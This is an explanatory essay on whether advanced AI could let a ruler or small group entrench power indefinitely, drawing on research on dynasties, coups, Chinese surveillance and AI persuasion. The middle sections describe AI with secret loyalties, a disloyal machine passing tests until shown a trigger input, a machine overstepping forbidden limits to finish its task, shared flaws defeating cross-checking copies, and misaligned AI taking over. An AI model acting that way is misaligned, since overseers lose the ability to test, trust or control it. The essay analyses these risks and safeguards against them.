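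How long Chinese imperial rule lasted depends on whether one counts reigns, dynasties or the whole system. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, studied the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE and found that they ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, or about a 6.7% chance of ending in any given year. Dynasties lasted much longer, though Washington State University reports a ceiling of around 300 years for Chinese states and dynasties over the past two millennia. The imperial system, with its emperor and appointed officials, lasted 2,132 years from the first unification to the last abdication, if one ignores the long periods when several rulers claimed the throne at once.

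Rebel leaders who completely defeated a dynasty and founded their own usually restored much the same government. Incumbents were insecure, but the order was locally stable for a very long time because successful challengers wanted to be emperor themselves. It was not an entrenched equilibrium, since no single incumbent kept challengers out.

Japan's shogunate fell in 1868, but the imperial family in whose name the shoguns had ruled still reigns. Mexico's ruling party lost the presidency under the 1917 constitution, which is still in force. Emperors, dynasties and ruling parties have all faced a high risk of losing power. The Chinese imperial system is better evidence that a society could stay closed to political competition, but it is a single case, and people notice it because it lasted so long.

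## How could advanced AI free rulers from depending on other people?

Rulers have always had to govern through other people. Soldiers, officials and heirs can refuse an order, join a plot or die, and even the longest-lived regimes managed these risks but never removed them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence could remove them, because a ruler could in principle use it to run an army, a police force and a civil service without employing anyone. The argument requires only that the AI be roughly as capable as people and stay loyal.

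### Four old causes of instability

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman sort the reasons why past governments fell into four groups: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion.

Of the four dangers to an incumbent, AGI does the least to prevent foreign intervention. The paper claims only that a world government would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted one. An incumbent with no outside rivals faces only the other three dangers.

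Death can disrupt an entrenched order because a new leader may want different things from the old one, and because each generation of voters replaces the last. AI systems do not age, and a ruler who kept copies of them in many places would not lose them to an accident or an assassin. Medical progress might also end ageing in humans.

New technology has often changed what people value and who holds power. Farming brought people together in larger settlements, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once people had invented everything important, a point called technological maturity. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think they could stop much earlier if one coalition controlled so many loyal machines that no invention could help a weak faction overtake it. The argument depends mostly on this second possibility, since nobody knows how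 far away technological maturity is.

A rebellion can succeed because the regime's own soldiers or police lead it or stand aside, or because the rebels defeat the forces that fight them. Loyal machines would prevent the first kind of rebellion, and a large enough advantage in force would prevent the second from succeeding. The first kind has been much more dangerous to rulers, since insiders removed about two thirds of the autocrats in Svolik's count.

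An incumbent could gain protection from a coup by automating only part of the army. In the game where each officer sides with the incumbent or a challenger, a plot succeeds once it includes more than a quarter of the army. If machines that always back the incumbent make up half of the army, plotters need more than half of the human officers. If machines make up three quarters, a plot fails even if every human officer joins it. But if a fault or hidden instruction turned all the machines against the incumbent at once, most of the army would be on the other side, and the human officers would do best to follow.

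### An institution that keeps its goals

Suppose a group with unchallenged military and economic power wants to make some goal permanent, such as banning certain weapons, maintaining reverence for a particular religion, or requiring that important decisions be made democratically.

The group first has to record its goal in enough detail. Written laws are short, and later readers have to guess how they apply to new cases. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by modern technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing a mind instead of a text. It could be a digital emulation of a human brain, if anyone learns how to make one, or an AI that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. William MacAskill, also writing for Forethought, compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution,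 instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

The record must then survive, which is the easiest part. Computers store information as separate digits, so an institution can keep several copies and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of changing between one check and the next. The chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about one in two billion with eleven. Computation can be protected similarly, by running each part several times and passing on the most common answer. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a calculation of 10¹⁸ steps needs only 1.5 times as much as one of 10¹² steps.

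These methods assume that errors are independent. But a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy stored on it, so the institution would also need to spread its copies across the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy all of them.

Storing a goal perfectly is no use if the machines that act on it pursue something else. Nobody has solved the alignment problem, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face an easier version. It would not need systems much more capable than people, and it could accept AI whose values only roughly matched its founders', because one handover to such an AI may distort those values less than repeated handovers between human generations. It could also use slow and expensive methods, since no competitor could overtake it with less careful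 AI. The lack of competition that lets such a regime fall behind in technology might therefore also give it time to make its AI reliable.

A loyal machine may still change as it works. It has to learn about the world, and if its values are mixed up with its beliefs and habits, as they seem to be in humans, learning could change its values too. Error correction would not prevent this, because the computer would store and run the altered values perfectly. The institution could reset its machines to a tested state as often as their jobs allowed. Where a job required long experience, copies with much less experience could supervise the machine doing it. For example, an AI engineer might spend years on a design while fresher copies of the same system had to approve each new idea.

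For an important decision, the institution could run several copies of the original mind and give each the evidence in a different order. If the order changed their verdicts, something other than the evidence was influencing them. If a particular argument kept unsettling the copies, the institution could train simpler systems to detect it and keep it from them. A very cautious institution could forbid philosophy or stop technological change altogether. Either measure would make its survival more plausible, but it would perform much worse. The institution might also greatly wrong the machines, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that AI systems might have interests that matter morally.

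The institution would also test its machines by simulating crises and temptations. Testers as able as the machine should notice any flaw that would give the simulation away. But testers can't create some situations. For example, they could easily check that two large prime numbers multiply to give a certain enormous number, but finding those primes from the product alone is practically impossible. A disloyal machine could therefore behave perfectly until somebody showed it the primes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising any machine that receives such an input, or examining its internal workings for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually make its AI transparent enough for such an examination.

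### Watching everyone else

The remaining danger comes from people and machines that do not share the institution's goal. In the most extreme arrangement that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider seriously, a loyal AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain, or somewhat more, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times world output at the time. But computation has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade. The slower rate would cut the annual cost to below $20 trillion after two decades, and the faster one would cut it to about $2.3 trillion after one. An economy run by AGI might also be much richer.

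They doubt that an institution would need to watch people so closely. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a force to match its own, and from leaving to settle parts of space it did not control. It could worry less about what people thought. In Kuran's model of hidden discontent, one person's protest sets off another's until a regime collapses. If machines kept the electricity on and guarded the ministries, the regime might survive even if the whole population protested.

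Their main uncertainty here is about hacking. A single institution that ran the world through connected computers might be vulnerable to a worldwide attack that a more divided world would survive.

They are most confident about storing the goal and fending off challengers, and less sure about getting machines to adopt the goal and keep it. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They think readers should give this a probability of at least 20%. These judgements are about whether such stability is possible, not how likely it is to happen.

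### Seizing power without many supporters

*AGI and Lock-in* mostly assumes that a dominant institution already exists. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group could become dominant. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running. Any of these people can refuse, but advanced AI could do their work instead.

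Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. A head of state or chief executive might openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody who helps build AI systems might give them a secret loyalty, which would survive as the systems spread through the army and the government. Or a few people might have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A small part of the army might be enough for a coup, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions when other units stayed out.

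In an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson said that if a president ordered illegal mass surveillance now, officials could question the order or carry it out slowly. Developers might instead program AI systems for "complete obedience", he said. The slowness of a civil service helps stop a ruler from acting alone.

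Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards that would build some of that resistance into the machines. Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions would have access to the most capable systems. Machines that obeyed the law above any person could guard an elected government as well as they could guard a dictator. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution could be safe from revolution and still let its population change it by voting. Such an order would be extremely stable but not entrenched, because challengers could still win office.

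Until AI can do every job, a ruler who wants it to be loyal to him personally still needs the engineers who train it and the workers who make its chips and supply its electricity. The engineers could be especially dangerous, since one of them might be able to change the loyalty of the whole AI army. The ruler has more reason than almost anyone to fear that his AI is secretly loyal to someone else. AI could eventually replace the engineers too, but he would then have to trust the AI systems that checked the others.

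### Would it matter if dictators never died?

Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. In an earlier interview, he gave an 80% chance that Stalin, had he never aged, would still rule Russia. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed with Caplan in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

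Sandberg used databases of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age affects his risk of losing power, then modeled what would happen if authoritarian rulers did not age. On average, they would stay in power only four years longer, on top of about twelve. He said that few dictators grow too old to hold on to power, and that most are removed by the people around them.

If rulers faced a constant yearly risk of losing power, an average reign of sixteen years would give an ageless dictator less than a 2% chance of ruling for another 65 years, the time between Stalin's death and Sandberg's talk. Caplan's 80% therefore looks far too high for an ordinary dictator. Stalin, however, had killed or frightened nearly everyone who could have removed him, and Sandberg's average includes many rulers who fell within a few years of taking office.

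Sandberg's estimate also assumes that rulers still depend on other people. In it, ending ageing raises the average reign from twelve years to sixteen. If the yearly risk of a reign ending were constant, that would mean a fall from about 8.3% to about 6.3%, so ageing accounts for about two percentage points and everything else for about six. Removing every risk except ageing would raise the average reign to about 48 years, and removing ageing as well would leave nothing in the calculation to end it. The 48-year figure is only rough, because real risks are not constant (Sandberg finds that they start high, fall, and then slowly rise). Still, longer lives would help a ruler much more once he had loyal machines.

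Regimes often outlive their rulers. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime was still in place through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after coups, civil wars and other kinds of exit. According to *When Dictators Die* (2016), 11 of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older, and most of their systems were likely to survive them. Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. The explanations he examines include longer lives and dictators getting better at staying in power.

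This doesn't refute Caplan. The Soviet and Chinese regimes would count among the 87% because they survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao, but both changed course dramatically afterwards. The sample also favours survival, since a dictator who dies in office has usually built a regime that nobody managed to overthrow. And if a regime had an 87% chance of surviving each death, it would have only about a 0.4% chance of surviving forty of them.

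### Heirs and subjects made to order

MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate his personality very closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies would not age, and MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered.

Stalin might be a poor choice to copy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that people's goals are partly about themselves. If a man who wants power for himself were copied, he and his copy would each want it for himself, and a Politburo full of Stalins could be at least as murderous as the original. They expect AI systems designed for the purpose to give their makers more control than copies of a person would.

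A ruler might also shape his subjects' preferences. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has designed, and thinks parents or governments may be able to choose the preferences of human children too. A dictator could then create subjects who sincerely supported him. He wouldn't need to watch them, so the dictatorship wouldn't have to be totalitarian. The dictator's dilemma would also disappear, because he would know what his subjects thought without relying on what they dared to tell him.

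Preferences could become fixed even without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances when old scientists die and younger ones with better views take their place. MacAskill thinks morality might progress the same way. Parents who chose their children's moral views could then stop that progress, even if each family decided for itself. People who could edit their own minds might also make a religious or political conviction permanent, perhaps to prove their loyalty to others who shared it.

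A ruler could not use this method on people already alive unless he could also alter their minds. For at least a generation, he would need some other way to stay in power. Designing loyal subjects also requires the same skill as building loyal soldiers, so a ruler who lacked the skill to build loyal soldiers could not rely on designing loyal subjects instead.

### Lock-in escape velocity in numbers

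An incumbent would not need all of this at the start. In MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, the first secure term lasts ten years and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before. If a government has a 95% chance of surviving each term, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of completing ten terms, which last 10,230 years in all.

| Terms completed | Total years | Chance if each term carries a 5% risk | Chance if the risk starts at 5% and halves each term | Chance if each term carries a 5% risk and there is also a fixed risk of 0.01% a year |
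|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 310 | 77% | 91% | 75% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 60% | 90% | 22% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 42% | 90% | Practically zero |
| 27 | 1.3 billion | 25% | 90% | Practically zero |

If the government faces a 5% risk of falling in every term, its chance of survival tends to zero as the number of terms grows. To have any chance of lasting forever, it must reduce the risk fast enough that the risks of all its future terms add up to a finite total. Halving the risk each term is fast enough, since 5% + 2.5% + 1.25% and so on comes to 10%. Reducing it to a half, then a third, then a quarter of the original 5% is too slow, because the total grows without limit.

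In practice, the limit hardly matters. Because the terms keep doubling, the government needs only 27 of them to last more than a billion years, and it would have a 25% chance of doing so even if the risk per term never fell. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the government can face the same risk over a longer term. A 5% risk is about 0.5% a year over the first ten-year term, but about 0.001% a year over the tenth term, which lasts 5,120 years. The yearly risk must fall about five-hundredfold between those terms, yet it did not fall at all in the past empires that Arbesman and Ciliberti studied.

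AI might bring about such a fall. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could start out stable enough to last a few decades and then improve its machines as it gained experience, since each mistake it noticed would make the next less likely. But an institution learns mainly from mistakes it survives. It could deal with small plots and minor faults for centuries without finding out how it would cope with a rare disaster. It also could not observe that it had a 95% chance of surviving the next 5,120 years. For both, it would have to rely on theory and simulation.

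The last column of the table shows what happens if planning cannot reduce some risk. A fixed risk of 0.01% a year would allow a very good chance of lasting a thousand years but practically no chance of lasting a million. Natural disasters are one candidate for such a risk. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of killing off humanity or permanently ending civilisation. If that risk never fell, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years would be about 37%. They think machines would do better, since most of the worst disasters block out sunlight, which machines with nuclear power or stored energy would not need. A flaw in the machines themselves seems a more serious candidate for a fixed risk.

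### Would the machines obey?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conceded in 2023 that people still knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling other people. Sometimes developers can't even foresee what a system will be able to do. Davidson told Gultasli that the AI company Anthropic had trained its model Claude Mythos to write software, and that it turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking too.

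A machine could be dangerous without rebelling. Suppose a ruler orders his machines to uncover every plot against him but forbids them to search his generals' files. A machine that put finishing the task above every limit might search the files anyway, and the ruler could not deter it with threats as he could a general. Until developers can rule out such behaviour, they can't build the machines that lasting entrenchment requires. An institution with no competitors might still solve this problem after decades of work.

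Using copies to check one another helps much less if the copies share a flaw. Suppose five copies vote on every decision, and each has a 1% chance of going wrong in a given year. If they go wrong independently, the chance that a majority goes wrong in the same year is about 0.001%. Now add a 0.1% yearly chance that a single flaw misleads all five. The total risk rises about a hundredfold, and adding more copies doesn't reduce the risk from the shared flaw. An institution run this way would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand.

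Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that large errors may not be independent. They suggest giving the copies different experiences and having some supervise without seeing everything the others see. An institution could go further and use machines of several different designs, which would be less likely to share a flaw. But it would then be harder to ensure that all the designs had the same goal, and machines with different goals could come into conflict. Human regimes make a similar choice when they divide their armed forces to prevent coups.

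If people keep building more capable AI without ever solving the alignment problem, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world. A ruler who handed his army to a disloyal AI would give it an easy way to take over. He would lose power, but ordinary politics would not necessarily return, because the AI might be even harder to remove than he was.

### Partners who fall out, and inventions that keep coming

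Even perfectly obedient machines need someone to give them orders. If several people control them together, each may be tempted to take over, much as the dictator's allies are in Svolik's model. Suppose two leaders share control and each one's half is worth 50. If either had a 60% chance of seizing the whole, worth 100, and would be left with nothing after failing, an attempt would be worth 60 on average. That is more than the half each already holds, so the partnership would be unsafe.

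AI might help them keep their bargain. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people who disagree could jointly design an AI to pursue a compromise and give it the force to uphold it. Any grab for power would then fail, so both partners could safely accept their half. Human rulers have never had an enforcer of this kind. MacAskill suggests something similar for treaties between countries, but notes that each side would need to be able to verify that the other's military and police machines were bound by the treaty. Both partners would still have a reason to cheat until they handed over control, and if the shared AI were secretly loyal to one of them, that partner would get everything.

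New technology could also upset an automated regime before it was secure. A loyal AI may not understand what a more capable, disloyal one is doing, so the institution might have to keep the best AI for itself or ban anything better. In his interview with Gultasli, Davidson suggested that AI might make technology advance ten times faster and speed up political crises by as much. If the dangers to a regime also came ten times faster, the 298-year average lifespan of Ciliberti's empires would shrink to about 30 years. Such rapid change is a reason to expect many rulers to fail. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see it as a reason why rulers would invest in stability early, since a human leader could otherwise live through centuries' worth of upheaval in one lifetime.

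Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that this century might be the most important in history, partly because AI could make lock-in possible. He later named this as one of the weakest parts of his argument in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He still finds lock-in plausible but says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about it. He expects technology to weaken most sources of change, including death, natural disasters and the limits on what a government can monitor. He is least sure about competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad.

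Karnofsky's main doubt is about how an incumbent would come to have no rivals and whether that would last. It doesn't arise for an incumbent that already has none. He also allows that people might deliberately protect freedom and variety, although they might have to put lasting limits on anyone who tried to end either.

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that a dictator who tried to entrench totalitarian rule indefinitely would have about a 5% chance of succeeding, if this is possible at all. It roughly estimates the overall chance of this happening over about the next century at below 1%. Both figures are low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. A ruler whose rivals had already gone would face much less resistance, so 5% is probably too low for that case, though nobody has published a careful estimate of how much higher it should be.

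## What has governments' use of AI shown so far?

Many governments have cameras that recognise faces and software that monitors social media, and anyone can now use a chatbot to argue a case, but no government yet has machines that could replace its whole army and civil service. The best evidence on surveillance comes from China, which has a strong ruling party but also serious foreign rivals, so this evidence can't directly show how an incumbent without rivals would fare.

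### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They matched 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from a database of news reports between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts in the same places. Police and other security agencies had signed about 28,000 contracts with makers of facial-recognition software.

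When a Chinese prefecture (a unit between a county and a province) had one standard deviation more unrest in a quarter, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. A changing local economy might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the test using only unrest they could predict from the weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can affect whether a crowd gathers, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. This gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

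To measure the effect on later unrest, they looked at how strongly unrest in each prefecture responded to the kind of weather that usually brings it. They couldn't just compare places with more and less facial recognition, because places with more unrest buy more of it. One standard deviation more facial recognition weakened the response by about a quarter. When agencies had bought surveillance cameras as well, the response was about half as strong, but cameras alone made no difference. AI that hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies had bought also made no difference, which counts against the idea that well-run places just have more AI and less unrest.

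The estimate is imprecise. With all the controls, the reduction is 28%, but the margin of error is roughly 2% to 54%. In average weather, facial recognition had almost no effect on the amount of unrest, so it seems to have weakened surges in unrest without lowering the usual level. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's stability.

Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and gave a larger share of new hires desk jobs. East Germany's secret police needed roughly one collaborator for every 80 to 160 inhabitants. When fewer people are involved, fewer can refuse an order or change sides, but the regime depends more on each remaining analyst.

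The contracts also helped the companies. In the two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products (49% more), around half of them for commercial customers. The gain was four to ten products, depending on the method, when compared with firms whose first contracts came from non-security agencies in similarly restless places. Firms with the security contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues suggest that access to police data helps because a firm can also use it to improve its commercial products. They conclude that an autocracy and its AI industry can strengthen each other, although most of the products they counted were small advances.

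Acemoglu and Robinson describe a pattern in which insecure rulers block new technology because it might weaken them. Facial recognition is an exception because it makes a ruler safer. Demand for it comes from unrest at home, so it could continue after the last foreign rival is gone. But the extra purchases were largest in the quarter after unrest and then faded. If the technology ended unrest, the police would have less reason to keep buying it.

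### Arrests in place of welfare

Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a dictator who can't tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to provide benefits to everyone, so that the mildly unhappy won't follow the committed opponents. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them costs less than providing those benefits. This partly solves what Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma, in which a ruler can't find out who supports him because people are afraid of him.

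Xu tested the argument on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced in stages. Its first phase linked population records to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a watch list bought a train ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, before about 280 others.

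Counties in the early prefectures later spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than the others, depending on the statistical method. In one comparison, relative to the others, their security spending rose by about 29 million yuan per county, while welfare spending fell behind by about 31 million and agricultural spending by about 10 million. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly.

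The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Xu used a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 and found about 0.1 extra detentions per pilot county per year, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. The result held when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests are most common.

The prefectures that finished the first phase early may have had unusually keen police, since Xu identifies them from a government award for good work. Xu reduces this problem by matching counties whose earlier spending had followed similar trends, and finds an increase of 6.9%. But all these results measure what local governments did, and more arrests needn't mean the regime became safer. By 2017, pilot and other counties had similar numbers of detentions again. The police may already have arrested most of the active dissidents, or dissidents may have learned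 to hide, and Xu can't tell which from the data.

### Do digitally repressive regimes last longer?

In "The Digital Dictators" (2020), reproduced in Diendan's *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright examined 91 dictatorships between 2000 and 2017, of which 37 collapsed. The survivors had used more digital repression on average, a category that includes internet shutdowns and online censorship as well as AI. Regimes that relied on digital repression also faced fewer protests. In the research behind the article, they found that dictatorships had added these tools to their older methods of repression rather than replacing them. They acknowledged there that they couldn't show that the tools caused regimes to last longer.

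A link like this could appear even if surveillance did nothing. Suppose every regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, and each one that survives ten years buys a surveillance system that doesn't work. About 40% of regimes fall before they can buy one, after about five years on average. The buyers last 30 years on average, or six times as long. Researchers can reduce this error by comparing regimes of the same age, but regimes that adopt surveillance differ in other ways too. They need money, engineers and a working bureaucracy to run the system, all of which might prolong their rule anyway. China's ruling party also came to power through a violent revolution, and such regimes lasted unusually long even before digital tools existed.

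Governments that buy surveillance also tend to crack down in other ways. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe how mass surveillance in China grew after 2012 alongside tighter control of civil society and heavier censorship. Beraja and colleagues control for changes that affected the whole country equally, but a crackdown that fell hardest on the places buying the most software could still explain part of their result.

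Selection can also make surveillance look less useful than it is. If frightened governments buy the most, as Chinese prefectures did after unrest, the heaviest users will include many regimes that were already in trouble. It is therefore hard to tell whether a simple comparison between countries overstates or understates how useful surveillance is.

### How well does AI persuade?

An incumbent who could win people over would have less need to watch or arrest them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their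 agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
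| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

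The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, but false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were very bad at noticing when their partner made things up.

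Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to tell apart from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation therefore does little to secure anyone's rule, though nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

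The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about ordinary policies. Changing someone's mind about a tax is much easier than persuading them to support a government that has arrested their brother.

### When both sides have the tools

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could concentrate power in two ways. The best systems might go to those who can pay most, or, if everyone had them, the companies that build them could decide which positions they argue for. But cheap persuasion might also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. A government can already hire thousands of people to argue for it, so in principle a small group gains more from a tool that does the work of thousands. The effect of persuasion fades quickly, though, which favours whoever can keep talking to people, usually the side that controls the networks. False claims also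 persuade about as well as true ones, so an opposition gets no automatic advantage from having the facts on its side.

Opposition groups were often quicker than governments to adopt digital tools. In the early 2010s, social media helped protesters remove long-ruling dictators in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen. In Körber-Stiftung's *Digital tools give repressive governments the upper hand*, Kendall-Taylor says that authoritarian governments then learned to use the same tools for repression.

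*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) uses game theory to show how a technology that helps both a ruler and the opposition can still strengthen the ruler, who can act before the opposition has organised. As an invented example, suppose an opposition left alone has a 20% chance of overthrowing a ruler who values his position at 100. Preventive arrests would halve that chance, which is worth 10 to him, but they cost 15, so he doesn't make them. New technology then raises the opposition's chance without arrests to 30%, but lets arrests remove 70% of it. The arrests are now worth 21 to him, so he makes them, and his risk of being overthrown falls from 20% to 9% even though the opposition has better tools.

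Surveillance may also prevent the defections that often decide whether a protest movement succeeds. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021), surveillance leaves protesters fewer chances to win over people who serve the regime. An officer with doubts can't safely discuss them if the regime reads his messages.

Still, several opposition movements have made good use of AI. During the 2020 protests in Belarus, a software developer demonstrated a program that he said could identify masked riot police. In Pakistan, the party of former prime minister Imran Khan used a clone of his voice to deliver speeches while he was in prison, and candidates it backed won more seats than any other group in the 2024 election. In Venezuela that year, journalists who feared arrest had computer-generated presenters read their reports. In each case,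 AI helped people get around arrest or censorship, but none of these efforts removed the incumbent. Belarus's president kept the loyalty of his security forces, and Khan stayed in prison while his opponents formed a government.

Surveillance has also failed to save governments. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh had spent years buying equipment to monitor phones and social media, and it cut off the internet in July 2024 as student protests spread. She fled in August after the army refused to keep firing on the crowds. Xu lists Syria among the regimes with a range of digital surveillance tools, yet a rebel offensive brought down Bashar al-Assad in less than two weeks that December, largely because his soldiers would not fight. These cases show that surveillance isn't enough to protect a ruler who still needs people to use force for him or her, but they don't show how a ruler with automated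 forces would have fared.

### Why a few quiet years prove little

Xu concludes that digital surveillance was effective for at least four years. Four years is far too short to distinguish a durable regime from a nearly permanent one. A regime with a 0.5% yearly risk of falling has a 98% chance of surviving four years, and one with a 0.01% risk has a 99.96% chance. If the two risks were considered equally likely at the start, four years of survival would raise the probability of the lower one from 50% to about 50.5%.

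Xu, like Beraja and colleagues, also compared places within a single country whose regime didn't fall, so neither study could measure how surveillance affected the regime's chance of falling. Less unrest in one prefecture may not make the national government safer, especially if the most determined protesters go elsewhere.

Popular protest accounts for only about a fifth of the irregular exits in Svolik's count, a far smaller share than coups. If a technology cut the risk from protest by a quarter, the total risk would fall by about 5%, and an average reign of twelve years would become about eight months longer. The benefit could be larger, because protests sometimes encourage generals to move against the ruler. Xu also argues that a ruler who can stop protests early needs the army less, which makes a military takeover less likely. But whoever runs the surveillance system has files on everyone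 in the government and could become a dangerous challenger.

Suppressing protest may also leave people just as discontented as before. In Kuran's example, ten people will each protest only once a certain number of others have joined, so arresting the one person willing to protest alone keeps everybody else at home. Xu's findings suggest that surveillance works partly this way, and that governments then spend less on keeping the rest of the population content. Xu also accepts that repression could make people hide their views more carefully, so the ruler might know less about them. Such an order would withstand small shocks, but a large one could still embolden several people to protest at once, and nobody could tell from the quiet years how large it would have to be.

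## Does AI make leading developers harder to displace?

A ruler who governs with AI depends on its developers, and a developer that nobody could replace might come to share the ruler's power or take it over. Korinek and Vipra (2024) warn in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for large AI models, that a few dominant developers could gain unprecedented power if AI comes to do most work. At the time, however, they found the market fiercely competitive.

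### What a newcomer has to pay for

A developer pays most of the cost of a model before it has any customers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and a finding that such spending on leading models had roughly tripled every year. Adapting a trained model to a particular use costs much less, and producing each answer costs very little. A company with ten times as many customers can therefore spread the training cost over ten times as many sales. It can also sell the same model to programmers, hospitals and travel agents.

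Newcomers also need chips and electricity. Korinek and Vipra cite a bank's estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In a shortage, companies that already own data centres have an advantage over those that have to rent them.

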